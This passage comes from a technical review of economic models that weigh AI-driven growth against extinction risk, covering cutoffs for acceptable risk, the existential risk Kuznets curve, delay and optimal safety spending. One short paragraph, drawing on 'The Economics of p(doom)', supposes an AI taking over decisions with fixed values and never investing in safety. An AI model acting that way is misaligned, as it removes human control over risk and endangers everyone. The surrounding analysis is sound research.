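Suppose experts put the extinction risk somewhere between 1 and 20 percent. A maxmin planner uses the worst case, 20 percent. For 10 percent growth in Jones's second model, she rejects the technology at γ = 2, where the cutoff is 4.9 percent, but accepts it under log utility, where the cutoff is 36 percent. A less extreme rule takes a weighted average of the worst and best cases. At γ = 2, a planner using this rule accepts the technology if she gives the worst case less than about a fifth of the weight.

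Another rule, the multiplier criterion, lets the planner consider any probability but penalises those far from her best guess. In the two-period example, it is equivalent to the second planner's rule. At her cutoff of 5.3 percent, the second planner behaves as if the risk were about 17.5 percent, with an allowance for the gap between that figure and her actual estimate. Her caution can therefore come either from disliking risk or from distrusting her estimate of it.

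*Robust Social Planning* (Mudekereza, 2025) opens with experts' disagreement about AI, including whether it could cause extinction. Mudekereza studies a planner who fears that everyone's beliefs are distorted and wants a policy that works well even if they are. Under his main assumptions, she adopts one person's beliefs and never an average. If three experts put the risk at 1, 5 and 30 percent, she rejects the average of 12 percent because she regards it as a statistical artefact with less support than any of the three estimates. At γ = 2, she would accept 10 percent growth if she adopted the first expert's estimate and refuse it if she adopted the third's. Mudekereza shows that averaging becomes possible under stricter conditions, including that people have different tastes and share some beliefs. His results address whose probability to use, but not how much risk to accept.

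Ambiguity aversion favours caution here only because Jones's planner knows exactly what happens if she rejects the technology. If the extinction risk were between 5 and 15 percent with the technology and between 0 and 30 percent without it, a maxmin planner would adopt it even if it brought no growth.

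## When standing still is risky too

In Jones's models, a society that turns the technology down faces no further risk of extinction. But nuclear weapons and the means to engineer viruses already exist. In *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner examine how the tradeoff changes when existing technology also carries a risk.

Suppose we change Jones's second model so that humanity already faces some yearly risk of extinction, and a successful AI would remove that risk as well as raise growth from 2 to 10 percent. If society rejects the AI, the planner adds the existing risk to the rate at which she discounts the future. The table shows how much this can change her cutoffs when v0 = 6 and ordinary death rates stay the same.

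| Curvature γ | No existing risk | 0.1% a year | 1% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36% | 40% | 60% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 9.6% | 38% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 6.6% | 35% |

At γ = 2, the planner values removing a yearly risk of 0.1 percent as much as growing at 10 percent instead of 2. Like longer lives, safety adds years, so it remains valuable even when yearly utility has a ceiling. Patience also matters more when there is an existing risk to remove. If the effective discount rate falls to 0.55 percent, an existing risk of 0.1 percent raises the cutoff at γ = 2 from 2.4 to 18 percent. These results hold only if the AI removes the existing risk. If it doesn't, the cutoff at γ = 2 and the usual discount rate is 5 percent, almost exactly what it was without an existing risk.

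### Time spent at each level of technology

Trammell and Aschenbrenner distinguish state risk from transition risk. State risk comes from having a technology, and a society faces it every year that it stays at a given level of technology. Transition risk comes from inventing or introducing something new, such as an AI with unknown effects.

Their simplest model has only state risk. The yearly risk, δ(A), depends on the level of technology, A, which rises without limit. Adding up the yearly risks over all time gives cumulative risk, X, and the chance that humanity never destroys itself is e^(−X). Technology passes through every level once, so the same total can be added up by level instead of by year:

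X = ∫ δ(A) × (1/Ȧ) dA

Here Ȧ is the amount by which technology improves in a year, so 1/Ȧ is the time society spends at each level. Faster progress shortens that time. Suppose a dangerous range of technology levels carries a 0.5 percent yearly risk of extinction. The total chance of extinction is 39 percent if society takes 100 years to pass through that range, and 22 percent if it takes 50.

This argument doesn't use a utility function, so it holds for every γ. But it requires the yearly risk to fall towards zero quickly enough at high levels of technology. Otherwise X is infinite, extinction is certain, and a temporary burst of progress only makes it happen sooner. A permanent speed-up can sometimes give such a society a chance of survival. For example, if the yearly risk is inversely proportional to the level of technology, extinction is certain when technology grows linearly with time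 but avoidable when it grows with the square of time.

Permanent stagnation is the worst case, because any constant yearly risk eventually kills everyone. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine a shock that sends the world back to 1924. The yearly risk might be lower there, but humanity would have to live through the nuclear standoffs again, and if it kept repeating those hundred years, it would presumably not survive every time.

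The argument also assumes that everything affecting risk speeds up together. In the paper's counterexample, the yearly risk is technology multiplied by a safety factor that improves on its own schedule:

δ = A × (1 + t)^(−2), with A = (1 + t)^k

Suppose t is in decades and the whole expression is scaled down so that the risk starts at 10 percent a decade. Humanity's chance of surviving for ever is then 82 percent if k = 0.5, 37 percent if k = 0.9, and zero if k is 1 or more. This example fits better than the balanced one if AI capabilities speed up while laws and safety research keep their old pace. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) makes the related point that a few years of steering research towards safety could be quite valuable without any programme to slow science down.

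### When the danger lies in inventing

If all risk is transition risk, a society that stops inventing is safe, but one that only slows down may gain nothing, since it still goes through the same inventions. To cover this case, Trammell and Aschenbrenner make the yearly risk proportional to Ȧ^ζ. The exponent ζ (zeta) describes how danger changes when inventions arrive closer together. At ζ = 1, two inventions in one year are as dangerous as the same two in successive years, so speed has no direct effect on cumulative risk. Faster progress lowers cumulative risk if ζ is below 1 and raises it if ζ is above 1.

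Jones's first model corresponds to ζ = 1. With yearly growth of 10 percent and a yearly risk of 1 percent, doubling consumption carries a 6.7 percent chance of extinction. Doubling it more slowly, at a proportionally lower yearly risk, carries the same chance, so his planner chooses the total amount of growth but not its speed.

State risk and transition risk together can make an intermediate growth rate the safest. Suppose existing technology carries a state risk of 0.1 percent a year, and invention adds a transition risk that is 0.1 percent a year at 2 percent growth and rises with the square of the growth rate (ζ = 2). The total risk each time technology doubles is then 6.7 percent at 2 percent growth, 8.3 percent at either 1 or 4 percent, and 16.5 percent at 10 percent, so 2 percent is the safest rate. If the state risk were four times as high, the safest rate would be 4 percent.

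The December 2025 version of *Existential Risk and Growth* makes this its main result. It concludes that the risk-minimising growth rate is typically positive and "may easily be high", and that below this rate there is no tradeoff between consumption and cumulative risk. A passage quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a business newsletter, adds that a sharply rising transition risk can make the safest rate finite, but that with any state risk "it remains positive". The newsletter takes this as a general case for speed, but a society already growing faster than the safest rate would reduce its risk by slowing down. Nobody has measured ζ, and the 10 percent growth in Jones's examples could be above or below the safest rate.

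### Why curvature decides whether risk falls

So far nothing explains why advanced technology should ever become safe. Trammell and Aschenbrenner argue that richer societies will pay for safety, and this part of their argument does depend on γ.

In the December 2024 version, technology A is the most that society could consume. The planner keeps a share x of it, so consumption is C = A·x, and gives up the rest for safety. Giving it up can mean paying for something like pandemic monitoring or leaving a dangerous technology unused. The yearly risk is

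δ = δ̄ × A^α × x^β

where δ̄ is a constant, α measures how fast new technology adds danger, and β measures how well sacrifice reduces it. The model requires β to be above 1, so that safety spending has diminishing returns, and also above α, which must itself be positive. Substituting x = C/A gives

δ = δ̄ × A^(α−β) × C^β

Whatever the value of γ, a society that freezes its consumption and puts all further growth into safety can bring the risk down if β is above α, but not if β is α or less. In the latter case, extinction is unavoidable under any policy that doesn't drive consumption to zero.

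Let V be the discounted value of humanity's future. Giving up 1 percent of consumption costs 1 percent of C^(1−γ) in utility this year. It also cuts the yearly risk by β percent, which is worth β percent of δV. While technology is primitive, the cost is larger, so the planner sacrifices nothing and the risk rises with technology. After a certain date she keeps cost and benefit equal, which means

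δ = C^(1−γ) / (β × V)

If γ is above 1, utility has a ceiling and V does too, while C^(1−γ) shrinks towards zero as consumption grows. The risk therefore falls exponentially, at a long-run rate of

(β − α)(γ − 1)/(β + γ − 1) × g

and humanity has some chance of surviving for ever. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call this rise and fall an existential risk Kuznets curve, after the pattern in which pollution first grows with income and later declines. At γ = 1, C^(1−γ) is always 1 and V keeps growing in a straight line, so the risk falls only in proportion to 1/t. That is too slow, and the yearly risks still add up to infinity. Below 1, V grows as fast as C^(1−γ), and the risk settles at a constant level above zero. So under this policy humanity can survive for ever if and only if γ is above 1.

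The paper's simulation uses γ = 1.5, growth and discount rates of 2 percent, α = 1, β = 2 and a current yearly risk of about 0.1 percent. It uses the same utility function as Growiec and Prettner, but today's consumption is only about nine times the zero-utility level, which gives a v of 4. The table below keeps v at 4 for every γ so that only curvature varies. The bottom row shows a society that stays at today's technology and sacrifices nothing.

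| Curvature γ | Yearly risk in the long run | Risk of extinction within 200 years | Chance of surviving for ever |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | settles at 0.3% | 39% | 0 |
| 1 | falls as 1/t | 30% | 0 |
| 1.01 | halves every 7,000 years | 30% | 4% |
| 1.1 | halves every 730 years | 28% | 28% |
| 1.5 | halves every 170 years | 22% | 65% |
| 2 | halves every 100 years | 17% | 78% |
| 3 | halves every 70 years | 13% | 86% |
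| No growth | stays at 0.1% | 19% | 0 |

High curvature in the utility function (a high γ) made the planner in Jones's models refuse risky growth, but here it makes growth safer. People who get little from extra consumption spend the money on protection instead.

Estimates of curvature fall on both sides of the threshold at γ = 1. Trammell and Aschenbrenner say they focus on γ above 1 partly to match the evidence, citing Chetty (2006), but Chetty's average estimates are below 1.

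Crossing the threshold also makes little difference in the near term. Moving γ from 1 to 1.1 raises the chance of surviving forever from zero to 28 percent but lowers the risk over the next 200 years by only two percentage points. Most of the difference arises over thousands of years, and one formula for safety spending is unlikely to hold for that long.

### How long it takes for speed to pay off

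Over 200 years, the society in the bottom row is safer than a growing one with γ = 1.5, but in the longer run it is less safe. Smaller changes of pace involve the same trade-off. In the paper's simulation, a sudden ten-year leap in technology raises the chance of surviving for ever by about 0.7 percentage points. By the same formulas, it also raises the risk of extinction within 50 years from 7.4 to 7.7 percent, because people reach the most dangerous period sooner. The leap reduces the risk only over periods longer than about a century.

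Trammell and Aschenbrenner point out in their 2025 slides that, in their model, concern for the short term can justify slowing technology down. This reverses the usual positions, in which people who worry about the distant future want to slow it down.

When γ is below 1, even people who care about the long run may prefer to stand still. Extinction is certain either way, so the choice depends on how soon it comes. At γ = 0.7, a society would last about 930 years on average if it stopped at today's technology, but fewer than 400 if it kept growing.

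For γ above 1, growth can also be too slow. If technology grows as t^k rather than exponentially, survival requires

k > (β + γ − 1) / [(β − α)(γ − 1)]

With the simulation's values, k must be above 5. At γ = 1.1 it must be above 21.

Planners who sacrifice consumption for safety also change the result for transition risk. Once she has begun to do so, a brief acceleration lowers cumulative risk if

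ζ < 1 + β/(γ − 1)

With β = 2, the limit on ζ is 5 at γ = 1.5 and 2 at γ = 3. High curvature weakens the case for speed here, because each further cut in consumption hurts more and the planner responds less to the extra danger. The condition also assumes that one safety measure can cover many experiments. Monitoring wastewater for new viruses works like that, but protective equipment has to be bought for every laboratory. Trammell and Aschenbrenner regard their treatment of transition risk as only an illustration, and expect that the result would not hold in other plausible models.

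### What the earlier model assumed

Aschenbrenner's first draft, from 2019, used a different model, in which workers and scientists divided their time between consumption goods and safety goods. Risk rose with total consumption and fell with total safety spending. If safety spending had the stronger effect, risk fell to zero even when society always devoted the same share of its resources to safety, so this result did not depend on the utility function. If consumption had a moderately stronger effect, risk rose and then fell. If its effect was much stronger and research ran into steeply diminishing returns, catastrophe was unavoidable. The 2020 version kept this structure. In 2024, Aschenbrenner and Trammell replaced it with a given path of technology and a single choice of x, and added the model without policy and the one with transition risk.

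According to *Summary: High risk, low reward*, the philosopher David Thorstad considers the Kuznets curve the best argument that humanity is passing through a temporary time of perils. He objects that the 2020 model makes consumption the source of danger, when the most worrying risks plausibly come from technological growth. Trammell and Aschenbrenner believe their newer model survives this criticism, since new technology now raises the risk at any given x. They are only partly right, because β is above α, so better technology still lowers the risk when consumption is held fixed. The model therefore assumes that a society can always offset the dangers it invents by spending on safety. Thorstad could reasonably question whether this holds for a pathogen that anyone can make at home.

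The older assumption, which ties risk to production, still has some merit. A weapon design does no damage by itself. If the danger comes from building and using things, the assumption is less strange than it looks, and a rich society can choose not to build the dangerous ones.

### If nobody is planning

The policy half of the argument also assumes that a planner, though perhaps impatient, sensibly weighs everyone's survival against everyone's consumption. In the 2019 forum thread *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, one commenter argued that countries build dangerous weapons because they fear being conquered, and that this fear doesn't fade as they get richer. AI companies face commercial pressure. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) finds that above a critical market size, firms race to build human-level AI even though its expected value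 to them is negative.

*The Economics of p(doom)* adds a failure specific to AI. If an AI takes over decisions and its values become fixed before anyone notices that consumption is raising the risk, it may never make the safety investments the Kuznets curve requires.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner's appendix suggests that current policy is far from the planner's. They take an estimate by Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley that spending $400 billion well over a decade would cut the chance of catastrophe in that decade from 1.85 percent to 1.75 percent or less. In their formula, this implies a β of at least 87, while their simulation uses 2. If the yearly risk is 0.1 percent and the future is worth about 200 years of today's consumption, the first extra dollar spent on safety would then be worth about $17, so a planner would already have spent it. Either the estimate is much too optimistic or current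 policy isn't following the rule that makes risk fall.

They accept that bad policy can weaken or reverse their result, but argue that the failure would have to be severe and lasting. They also stress that they do not oppose regulating dangerous technologies, since stricter rules are the main benefit of growth in their model. The argument about time spent at each level still holds without a planner, but it then gives no reason to expect the dangerous levels to end.

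### Waiting instead of refusing

A society can delay a technology instead of adopting it now or rejecting it for good. Houlden's extension of Jones keeps Jones's CRRA utility but lets the economy grow without AI and allows a pause for safety work. A version of Jones's second model shows how curvature affects the length of such a pause.

Suppose the AI would kill everyone with probability P if launched today, and safety work reduces P at a rate s. While the planner waits, consumption grows at g0 and existing technology carries a yearly extinction risk m. A successful launch raises growth to g1 and removes m. If W is welfare after a successful launch and W′ is the extra welfare from starting with one more unit of consumption, she should launch when

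P/(1 − P) = [(g1 − g0)·c·W′ + m·W] / [u(c) + s·W]

The numerator is the loss from waiting another year if the AI is safe, which includes forgone growth and exposure to the existing risk. The denominator is the gain from waiting another year if the AI is deadly, which includes one more year of life and a better chance that the launch goes well.

In the table, the risk starts at 50 percent, and safety work removes a tenth of it each year. Growth rises from 2 to 10 percent at launch, the effective discount rate is 2 percent, and v0 is 6. Each entry gives the length of the wait, with the risk at launch in brackets.

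| Curvature γ | No existing risk | 0.1% a year | 1% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21 years (5.7%) | 19 years (6.4%) | 13 years (13%) |
| 2 | 41 years (0.7%) | 33 years (1.6%) | 17 years (8.4%) |
| 3 | 62 years (0.08%) | 37 years (1.0%) | 18 years (7.8%) |

The planner with log utility is far more careful when she has the option to wait. If she had to take the AI now or never, she would accept any risk up to 36 percent. When she can wait, she turns down even a 20 percent risk, which she would otherwise accept, and holds off for 12 years until the risk has fallen below 6 percent.

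Depending on the curvature of the utility function, the wait ranges from 21 to 62 years with no existing risk, but only from 13 to 18 years with an existing risk of 1 percent a year. The range narrows because the main drawback of delay is then the danger of dying in the meantime, and every planner values survival at a similar number of years. Ordinary deaths play the same role in Bostrom's model, which is one reason his delays are short. In both models, waiting helps only if safety work progresses during the wait.

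Uncertainty is another reason to wait. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024), Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman study a society that learns over time how dangerous a new technology is, and conclude that it should adopt the technology gradually. They also find that faster growth calls for slower adoption when the potential harm is large and grows with the technology's productivity.

The basic reason for waiting to learn doesn't depend on the curvature of the utility function. Suppose a technology has an 80 percent chance of being safe and worth $20 trillion, and otherwise does $60 trillion of permanent damage. Adopting it now is worth 0.8 × 20 − 0.2 × 60, or $4 trillion on average. If five years of study would reveal whether it is safe, waiting is worth $12.5 trillion at a discount rate of 5 percent, even to a planner who cares only about the average. If people could undo the damage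 as soon as they discovered it, she would do better to adopt at once. Extinction is the clearest case of irreversible damage, but the risk of it also limits what people can learn by using the technology, since the first clear proof of the danger might come too late.

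## How much to spend on safety

A society that is going to build advanced AI still has to decide how much to spend on making it safer. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) compares this decision to the response to Covid-19, when Americans gave up about 4 percent of GDP because of a disease with a death rate of about 0.3 percent. Many experts think the risk from advanced AI is at least that high, so Jones suggests that a similar sacrifice could be worthwhile.

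The comparison is loose because the 0.3 percent counts people who died despite the lost output, which doesn't measure what the sacrifice achieved. Jones also doesn't claim that 4 percent was the right amount to give up. Chevalier (2025), in *Existential AI risk*, adds that people who stayed at home mainly protected themselves, while a country that pays to prevent extinction also protects every other country.

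Jones's second calculation uses the value of a statistical life. At $10 million a life, removing a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 to each American, which is more than a year's GDP per person (about $85,000). Spread over two decades, that is roughly 5 percent of GDP a year. This is the most people should pay to remove the whole risk, and real spending would remove only part of it.

### The spending model

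In Jones's model, people give up a share s of their income for T years, after which the danger either kills everyone or passes. The probability of extinction is

P(s) = P0 × [1 − φ + φ × (1 − ξ)^(T·s)]

P0 is the risk if nobody spends anything, φ is the share of that risk that spending can remove, and ξ is the fraction of the removable part that spending one year's GDP would remove. In the baseline, P0 is 1 percent, φ and ξ are both one-half, and T is ten years. Spending a year's GDP therefore cuts the risk from 1 percent to 0.75 percent.

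The planner keeps spending until the last dollar costs as much utility as it saves. Jones writes this as

s/(1 − s) = η × P × L

where η is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1 percent, and L is the value of a person's remaining life in years of consumption. Ten million dollars is about 180 times the $56,000 that the average American consumed in 2023. With a guess of 0.01 for η and a risk of 1 percent, the right-hand side is 1.8 percent. The baseline uses a lower L of about 120, because a 40-year-old will have only 30 years left when the danger arrives.

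| Case | Share of GDP to spend each year |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 15.8% |
| Initial risk of 0.5% | 8.3% |
| Initial risk of 2% | 23.2% |
| Money can remove only 20% of the risk | 5.9% |
| A year's GDP eliminates only 20% of the removable part | 7.2% |
| A life is worth $5 million | 8.3% |
| Danger arrives after 20 years | 10.2% |
| Future people count, as many as are alive today | 29.5% |

Only the last of these cases gives any weight to future generations. Jones also ran ten million simulations with parameters drawn at random, including an initial risk between 0 and 2 percent. Optimal spending averaged 8.1 percent of GDP and was at least 1 percent in 65 percent of the runs. It was zero in a third of them, because the risk was very small or money did little to reduce it. With the other parameters at their baseline values, optimal spending is zero if the initial risk is 0.1 percent, or if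 spending is a fifth as effective as in the baseline.

Jones told Gilson (2026) that he can't give an exact figure but that it is "way bigger than anything we're spending now".

### Ten years of payments

The baseline result fails a simple cost-benefit check. Spending 15.8 percent of income for ten years costs the average American about $88,000, even if we count only the $56,000 she consumes each year as income. This spending lowers the extinction risk from 1 percent to 0.67 percent. If we use Jones's figure of $7.5 million for the value of her life by the time the danger arrives, that reduction is worth about $25,000 to her.

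The cause appears to be a mismatch of units. Jones's planner chooses s so that

u′(c) = −P′(s) × V

where V is the discounted utility of the rest of a person's life. The left side is the cost of giving up a little more consumption for one year. The right side is the benefit of giving it up in all T years, so the cost should be T × u′(c). Jones's slides from August 2025 use the same rule. His calculation with the value of a statistical life avoids the problem, because it spreads the $100,000 over the years in which people pay.

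When the cost is counted in every year, the best level of spending is zero in the baseline and in every other row of the table except the last, where it falls from 29.5 to 2.7 percent. The next table gives estimates of the effect on the simulations.

| Simulation | Average share, Jones | Runs with no spending, Jones | Average share, every year counted | Runs with no spending, every year counted |
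|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk of 0 to 2% | 8.1% | 33% | about 0.5% | about 85% |
| Same, with future people counted | 18.4% | 15% | about 2.5% | about 60% |
| Risk of 0 to 10% | 20.7% | 13% | about 4% | about 50% |

Jones's broader conclusion can survive this correction if the risk is higher than his low baseline. In a survey he cites of more than 2,500 AI researchers, the median estimate of existential risk was 5 or 10 percent, depending on the question. With the cost counted properly and his other baseline values unchanged, a 5 percent risk justifies spending 8.3 percent of GDP a year for ten years, and a 10 percent risk justifies 15.8 percent. If the risk is below about 2.4 percent, the planner spends nothing. The case for very large spending therefore depends on a risk of several percent, on spending that reduces risk more effectively than Jones assumes, or on concern for future generations.

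### Why curvature matters less

Jones uses γ = 2 throughout. In his version of the rule, baseline spending on safety would be 18.0 percent of GDP at γ = 1 and 14.2 percent at γ = 3. In his second model of whether to accept the technology, raising γ from 1 to 3 lowers the risk cutoff for 10 percent growth from 36 percent to 1.9 percent.

The difference comes from how much consumption changes. A planner deciding whether to accept the technology has to value consumption at many times today's level, and the three utility functions give different values for it. When she pays for safety, she gives up some of today's consumption to keep a life like today's. If the payment is small, she only needs to know v, the value of a year of life today, which modellers can match to the value of a statistical life at every γ.

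Suppose consumption would otherwise stay at today's level for ever and v is 6. To remove an immediate extinction risk P, people would give up at most a share s of their consumption every year, where

u(1 − s) = (1 − P) × 6

For small risks s is close to 6P, and γ has dropped out.

| Risk removed | γ = 1 | γ = 2 | γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.6% | 0.6% | 0.6% |
| 1% | 5.8% | 5.7% | 5.5% |
| 10% | 45% | 37.5% | 33% |
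| 50% | 95% | 75% | 62% |

When the payment takes a large share of income, the curvature of the utility function matters again. People with a higher γ pay less, because each further cut in consumption hurts them more.

The curvature of the utility function also matters if the planner counts what AI would do for the survivors, which Jones leaves out of L to be conservative. Under log utility, with an effective discount rate of 2 percent, growth of 10 percent a year makes the future 83 percent more valuable than constant consumption would. At γ = 2, the gain is only 14 percent. The log-utility planner therefore has the most to lose from extinction and would spend more on safety, even though she accepts the most risk when the only choice is whether to take the technology. These choices are consistent because both follow from the high value she places on living with the technology.

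### Seven-eighths of consumption for ever

*The Economics of p(doom)* gives a much larger figure. With log utility, 3 percent discounting and 30 percent growth, Growiec and Prettner's planner would permanently give up 87.5 percent of consumption to remove a 10 percent risk of immediate extinction.

Their measure compares two futures. In one, AI is certain to be safe but people lose a fixed share of their consumption in every year. In the other, they keep all of it and face the risk. The planner's willingness to pay is the share that makes the two equally good. Under log utility it is

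1 − exp[−P × (v0 + g/ρ)]

where g is growth with AI and ρ is the discount rate. Their v0 is about 10.8 and g/ρ is 10, so with P at 10 percent the result is 1 − exp(−2.08), or 87.5 percent.

Most of the gap between this and Jones's figures comes from different assumptions about the size of the risk and the growth AI would bring. The table changes one assumption at a time and keeps each change in the rows below.

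| Assumption changed | Share of consumption given up every year |
|---|---|
| None | 87.5% |
| v0 is 6 | 80% |
| Consumption stays at today's level | 45% |
| The risk is 1% | 5.8% |

At a 3 percent discount rate, paying 5.8 percent of consumption every year forever is equivalent to giving up about 1.9 years of consumption. Jones values removing a 1 percent risk at about 1.2 years. His figure is lower mainly because he counts only the remaining lives of people alive today, while Growiec and Prettner's planner counts an endless future.

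The sacrifice is also less severe than it sounds. In an economy growing at 30 percent a year, people who gave up seven-eighths of their consumption would return to today's level within seven years. Under log utility, the planner is in effect accepting a seven-year delay in getting rich to remove a one-in-ten chance of extinction.

Growiec and Prettner report results only for log utility, which they call conservative, because at higher curvature their planner would refuse the technology or give up almost everything. Those choices follow largely from the very high value of life in their utility function when γ is above 1. With v0 at 6, removing a 1 percent risk is worth 15 percent of consumption a year under log utility and 43 percent at γ = 2. Higher curvature raises the payment here because most of it comes from future people rich enough to hardly miss the money. Curvature's small role in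 Jones's calculation therefore depends on people paying now, out of incomes like today's.

Growiec and Prettner conclude that underinvestment in AI safety is "colossal", citing an estimate that the world spent around $50 million on reducing catastrophic AI risks in 2020. But 87.5 percent is the most the planner would pay for complete safety. If complete safety isn't available, she can't use that figure to decide how much to spend.

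### Does the money buy safety?

Nobody has measured how much risk a given amount of spending removes. In his slides, Jones calls the first back-of-the-envelope calculation incomplete for this reason, and Lashkari puts two question marks beside the guess that η is 0.01.

Jones says it is straightforward to justify spending $100 billion on safety, about a third of 1 percent of American GDP. If there are 340 million Americans and each life is worth $7.5 million, the spending breaks even if it cuts the risk of extinction by about 0.004 percentage points, or one chance in 25,000. This calculation requires neither γ nor an estimate of the total risk.

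Under Jones's baseline assumptions, the first $100 billion fails the cost-benefit test because it cuts the risk by only about 0.001 percentage points. Shulman and Thornley, in *Longtermism's Limited Role*, argue that standard cost-benefit analysis justifies much more spending on catastrophic risks, without appealing to the far future. They estimate that $400 billion would lower the chance of catastrophe by 0.1 points, which works out to about 0.025 points per $100 billion. If the catastrophe would kill everyone, that reduction is six times what the test requires. The two assumptions about effectiveness differ by a factor of more than 20, and neither is based on past results.

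Jones's assumption probably understates how much the first dollars would achieve. He chose ξ by imagining what a whole year's GDP would achieve, then drew a smooth curve back to zero. Spending has been so low that some cheap, useful work probably remains undone. That supports spending far more than $50 million, but it doesn't show that the hundredth billion would do much good.

Money could also make things worse. In the comments on the online forum post *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* (orders of magnitude), one reader points out that many people working on AI risk accuse each other of increasing it. This reader would be very concerned that $100 billion a year from a government could do net harm. According to another comment, the best global health charities save a life for about $5,000. If they could absorb $100 billion at that price, they would save 20 million people.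 AI safety spending would have to cut the risk of extinction by a quarter of a percentage point to save as many of the world's eight billion people on average.

Chevalier looks at what governments have paid to prevent extinction. The United States has spent, on a generous estimate, $3 billion on defence against asteroids, and she guesses that this halved a risk of about 2.4 in a million a year. Over ten years, that is roughly $0.75 million for each American life saved, a tenth of Jones's $7.5 million. If more money would have bought more protection at the same price, the country spent too little by its own standards, even though only 9 percent of Americans in a 2023 survey thought NASA shouldn't do this work. She suggests that voters may find tiny probabilities hard to judge, or may not value extinction as the sum of individual deaths. Most other countries spend almost nothing and rely on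 American and European efforts. Deflecting an asteroid is also a much better-defined task than making AI safe.

Lashkari doubts that safety spending is separate from the decision about how fast to develop AI, since most proposals for reducing the risk would also affect development. If safety mainly means building AI more slowly or leaving some systems unbuilt, people forgo growth, including consumption far above today's level. The planner must then weigh the value of that consumption, which again depends heavily on γ.

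## How far small changes in assumptions move the answer

In Jones's one-off gamble, a planner with γ = 2 accepts an extinction risk of up to 4.9 percent in return for 10 percent growth. The table changes one input at a time and keeps the others at Jones's values. The last column gives the input value at which the maximum acceptable risk would double.

| Input | Jones's value | Changed to | Cutoff | Value that doubles the cutoff |
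|---|---|---|---|---|
| Curvature γ | 2 | 1.5 | 10.3% | 1.53 |
| Yearly death rate with the technology | 1% | 0.9% | 9.7% | 0.9% |
| Value of a year of life, v0 | 6 | 3 | 8.7% | 2.6 |
| Growth without the technology | 2% | 1% | 7.3% | 0.4% |
| Growth with the technology | 10% | 30% | 6.3% | none |
| Effective discount rate | 2% | 3% | 5.5% | none |
| Value of a year of life, v0 | 6 | 12 | 2.6% | |

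Cutting the ordinary death rate by a tenth doubles the cutoff for acceptable existential risk. Tripling the growth rate raises the cutoff by less than a third, and even infinite consumption raises it only to 7.1 percent. If the technology instead raised the death rate from 1 to 1.1 percent, perhaps through new weapons or accidents, the cutoff would fall to almost zero.

The mortality row makes the medical progress required look greater than it is. Cutting the death rate by a tenth raises the average lifespan from 100 years to 111 in Jones's model, but it would add little more than a year with real death rates, which rise with age.

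γ is also more uncertain than long-run growth. American growth has averaged 2 percent for 150 years, so a long-run rate of 1 percent would be surprising, but a γ of 1.5 would not be. HM Treasury's *Green Book supplementary guidance discounting* cites values of 1.0, 1.3 and 1.5 but adopts 1.0. These values give cutoffs of 36, 15 and 10 percent.

Changing one input at a time hides how the inputs interact. Tripling growth raises the cutoff by about 30 points under log utility, from 36 to 67 percent, but by only 1.4 points at γ = 2. Raising the discount rate from 2 to 3 percent increases the cutoff at γ = 2, lowers it under log utility, and makes no difference when γ is about 1.47. Making all six of the changes that raise the cutoff brings it to 32 percent, although their separate effects add up to only 23. In the other direction, a planner with γ = 2.5, v0 of 12, a discount rate of 1 percent,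 and growth of 5 percent with the technology and 3 percent without it has a cutoff of 0.3 percent. No single assumption in either case is unusual, but the first cutoff is about a hundred times the second.

### Steep responses and reversals

The cutoff can change a lot without causing a reversal, meaning a change in whether the planner should accept the technology. Every cutoff in the table is above zero, so in every row she would accept a technology that is safe enough.

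In Jones's first model, the planner chooses how long to run the technology. Under log utility with 10 percent growth, she runs it for 40 years if the yearly risk is 1 percent, for three months if it is 1.66 percent, and not at all above 1.67 percent. At γ = 2, she runs it for only 4.5 years if the yearly risk is 1 percent, and the cutoff is still 1.67 percent. As the risk rises from 1 percent to the cutoff, the running time therefore falls about nine times as fast under log utility.

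To find a reversal point, set the welfare of the two options equal and solve for the input in doubt. In this model, the decision flips when

δ × v0 = g

A reader can calculate how far the input she distrusts most would have to move to change the verdict. If we start from Jones's numbers with a yearly risk of 1 percent and change one input at a time, the planner leaves the technology off if the risk is above 1.67 percent, if growth is below 6 percent, or if a year of life is worth more than ten years of consumption. The figure of forty years does not show these thresholds. British officials call them switching values, and HM Treasury's *Green Book supplementary guidance examples of appraisal calculations* covers them in a separate chapter from sensitivity analysis.

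The cutoff P* is the probability of extinction at which the verdict reverses. Someone who already has a view of the risk can instead solve for the values of the other inputs that would make the gamble acceptable. The next table does this for 10 percent growth, with γ held at 2 in the last two columns.

| Extinction risk | Accept if γ is below | Accept if v0 is below | Accept if the death rate with the technology is below |
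|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4.0 | 32.5 | 1.08% |
| 5% | 1.98 | 5.8 | 1.00% |
| 10% | 1.51 | 2.5 | 0.89% |
| 20% | 1.19 | none | 0.69% |

(At a 20 percent risk, v0 would have to be 0.83, which is below its minimum of 1.)

Someone who puts the risk at 1 percent doesn't need a precise value for γ, since she would refuse only if it were above 4. If she puts the risk at 10 percent, her decision depends on whether γ is above or below about 1.5, and much of the evidence lies close to that value. Using only the best estimate of the highest acceptable risk, 4.9 percent, she would accept in the first case and refuse in the second, but she would not see that the second decision is much less secure.

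Reversal points are also a good way to test claims that a result is robust. *The Economics of p(doom)* says its results hold for a wide variety of parameter choices and that only utility without a ceiling can overturn its planner's caution. In its own case of γ = 1.5, where utility has a ceiling, with 30 percent growth and 3 percent discounting, a planner facing a 5 percent risk of immediate extinction switches to accepting it once a year of life is worth less than about $900,000. The paper's utility function implies that a year is worth $17 million, while Jones's calibration implies about $250,000. Growiec and Prettner vary growth, discounting and curvature in their tables, but not the subsistence level, which puts the value of life so far above the reversal point.

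The analysis in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) centers on a reversal point. A regulator promises to keep the monthly risk of catastrophe below a ceiling and to delay AI development by no more than a year, without knowing how productive safety research is. If nobody did any safety research, the final model's risk would be 57 times the ceiling, so researchers have to halve it almost six times. At the assumed productivity, that takes at least 17.2 months with all computing power devoted to safety. Development can take at most 30 months, 18 at full speed plus 12 of delay. No policy can therefore keep both promises if safety research is less than 57 percent as productive as assumed (17.2 / 30 = 0.57).

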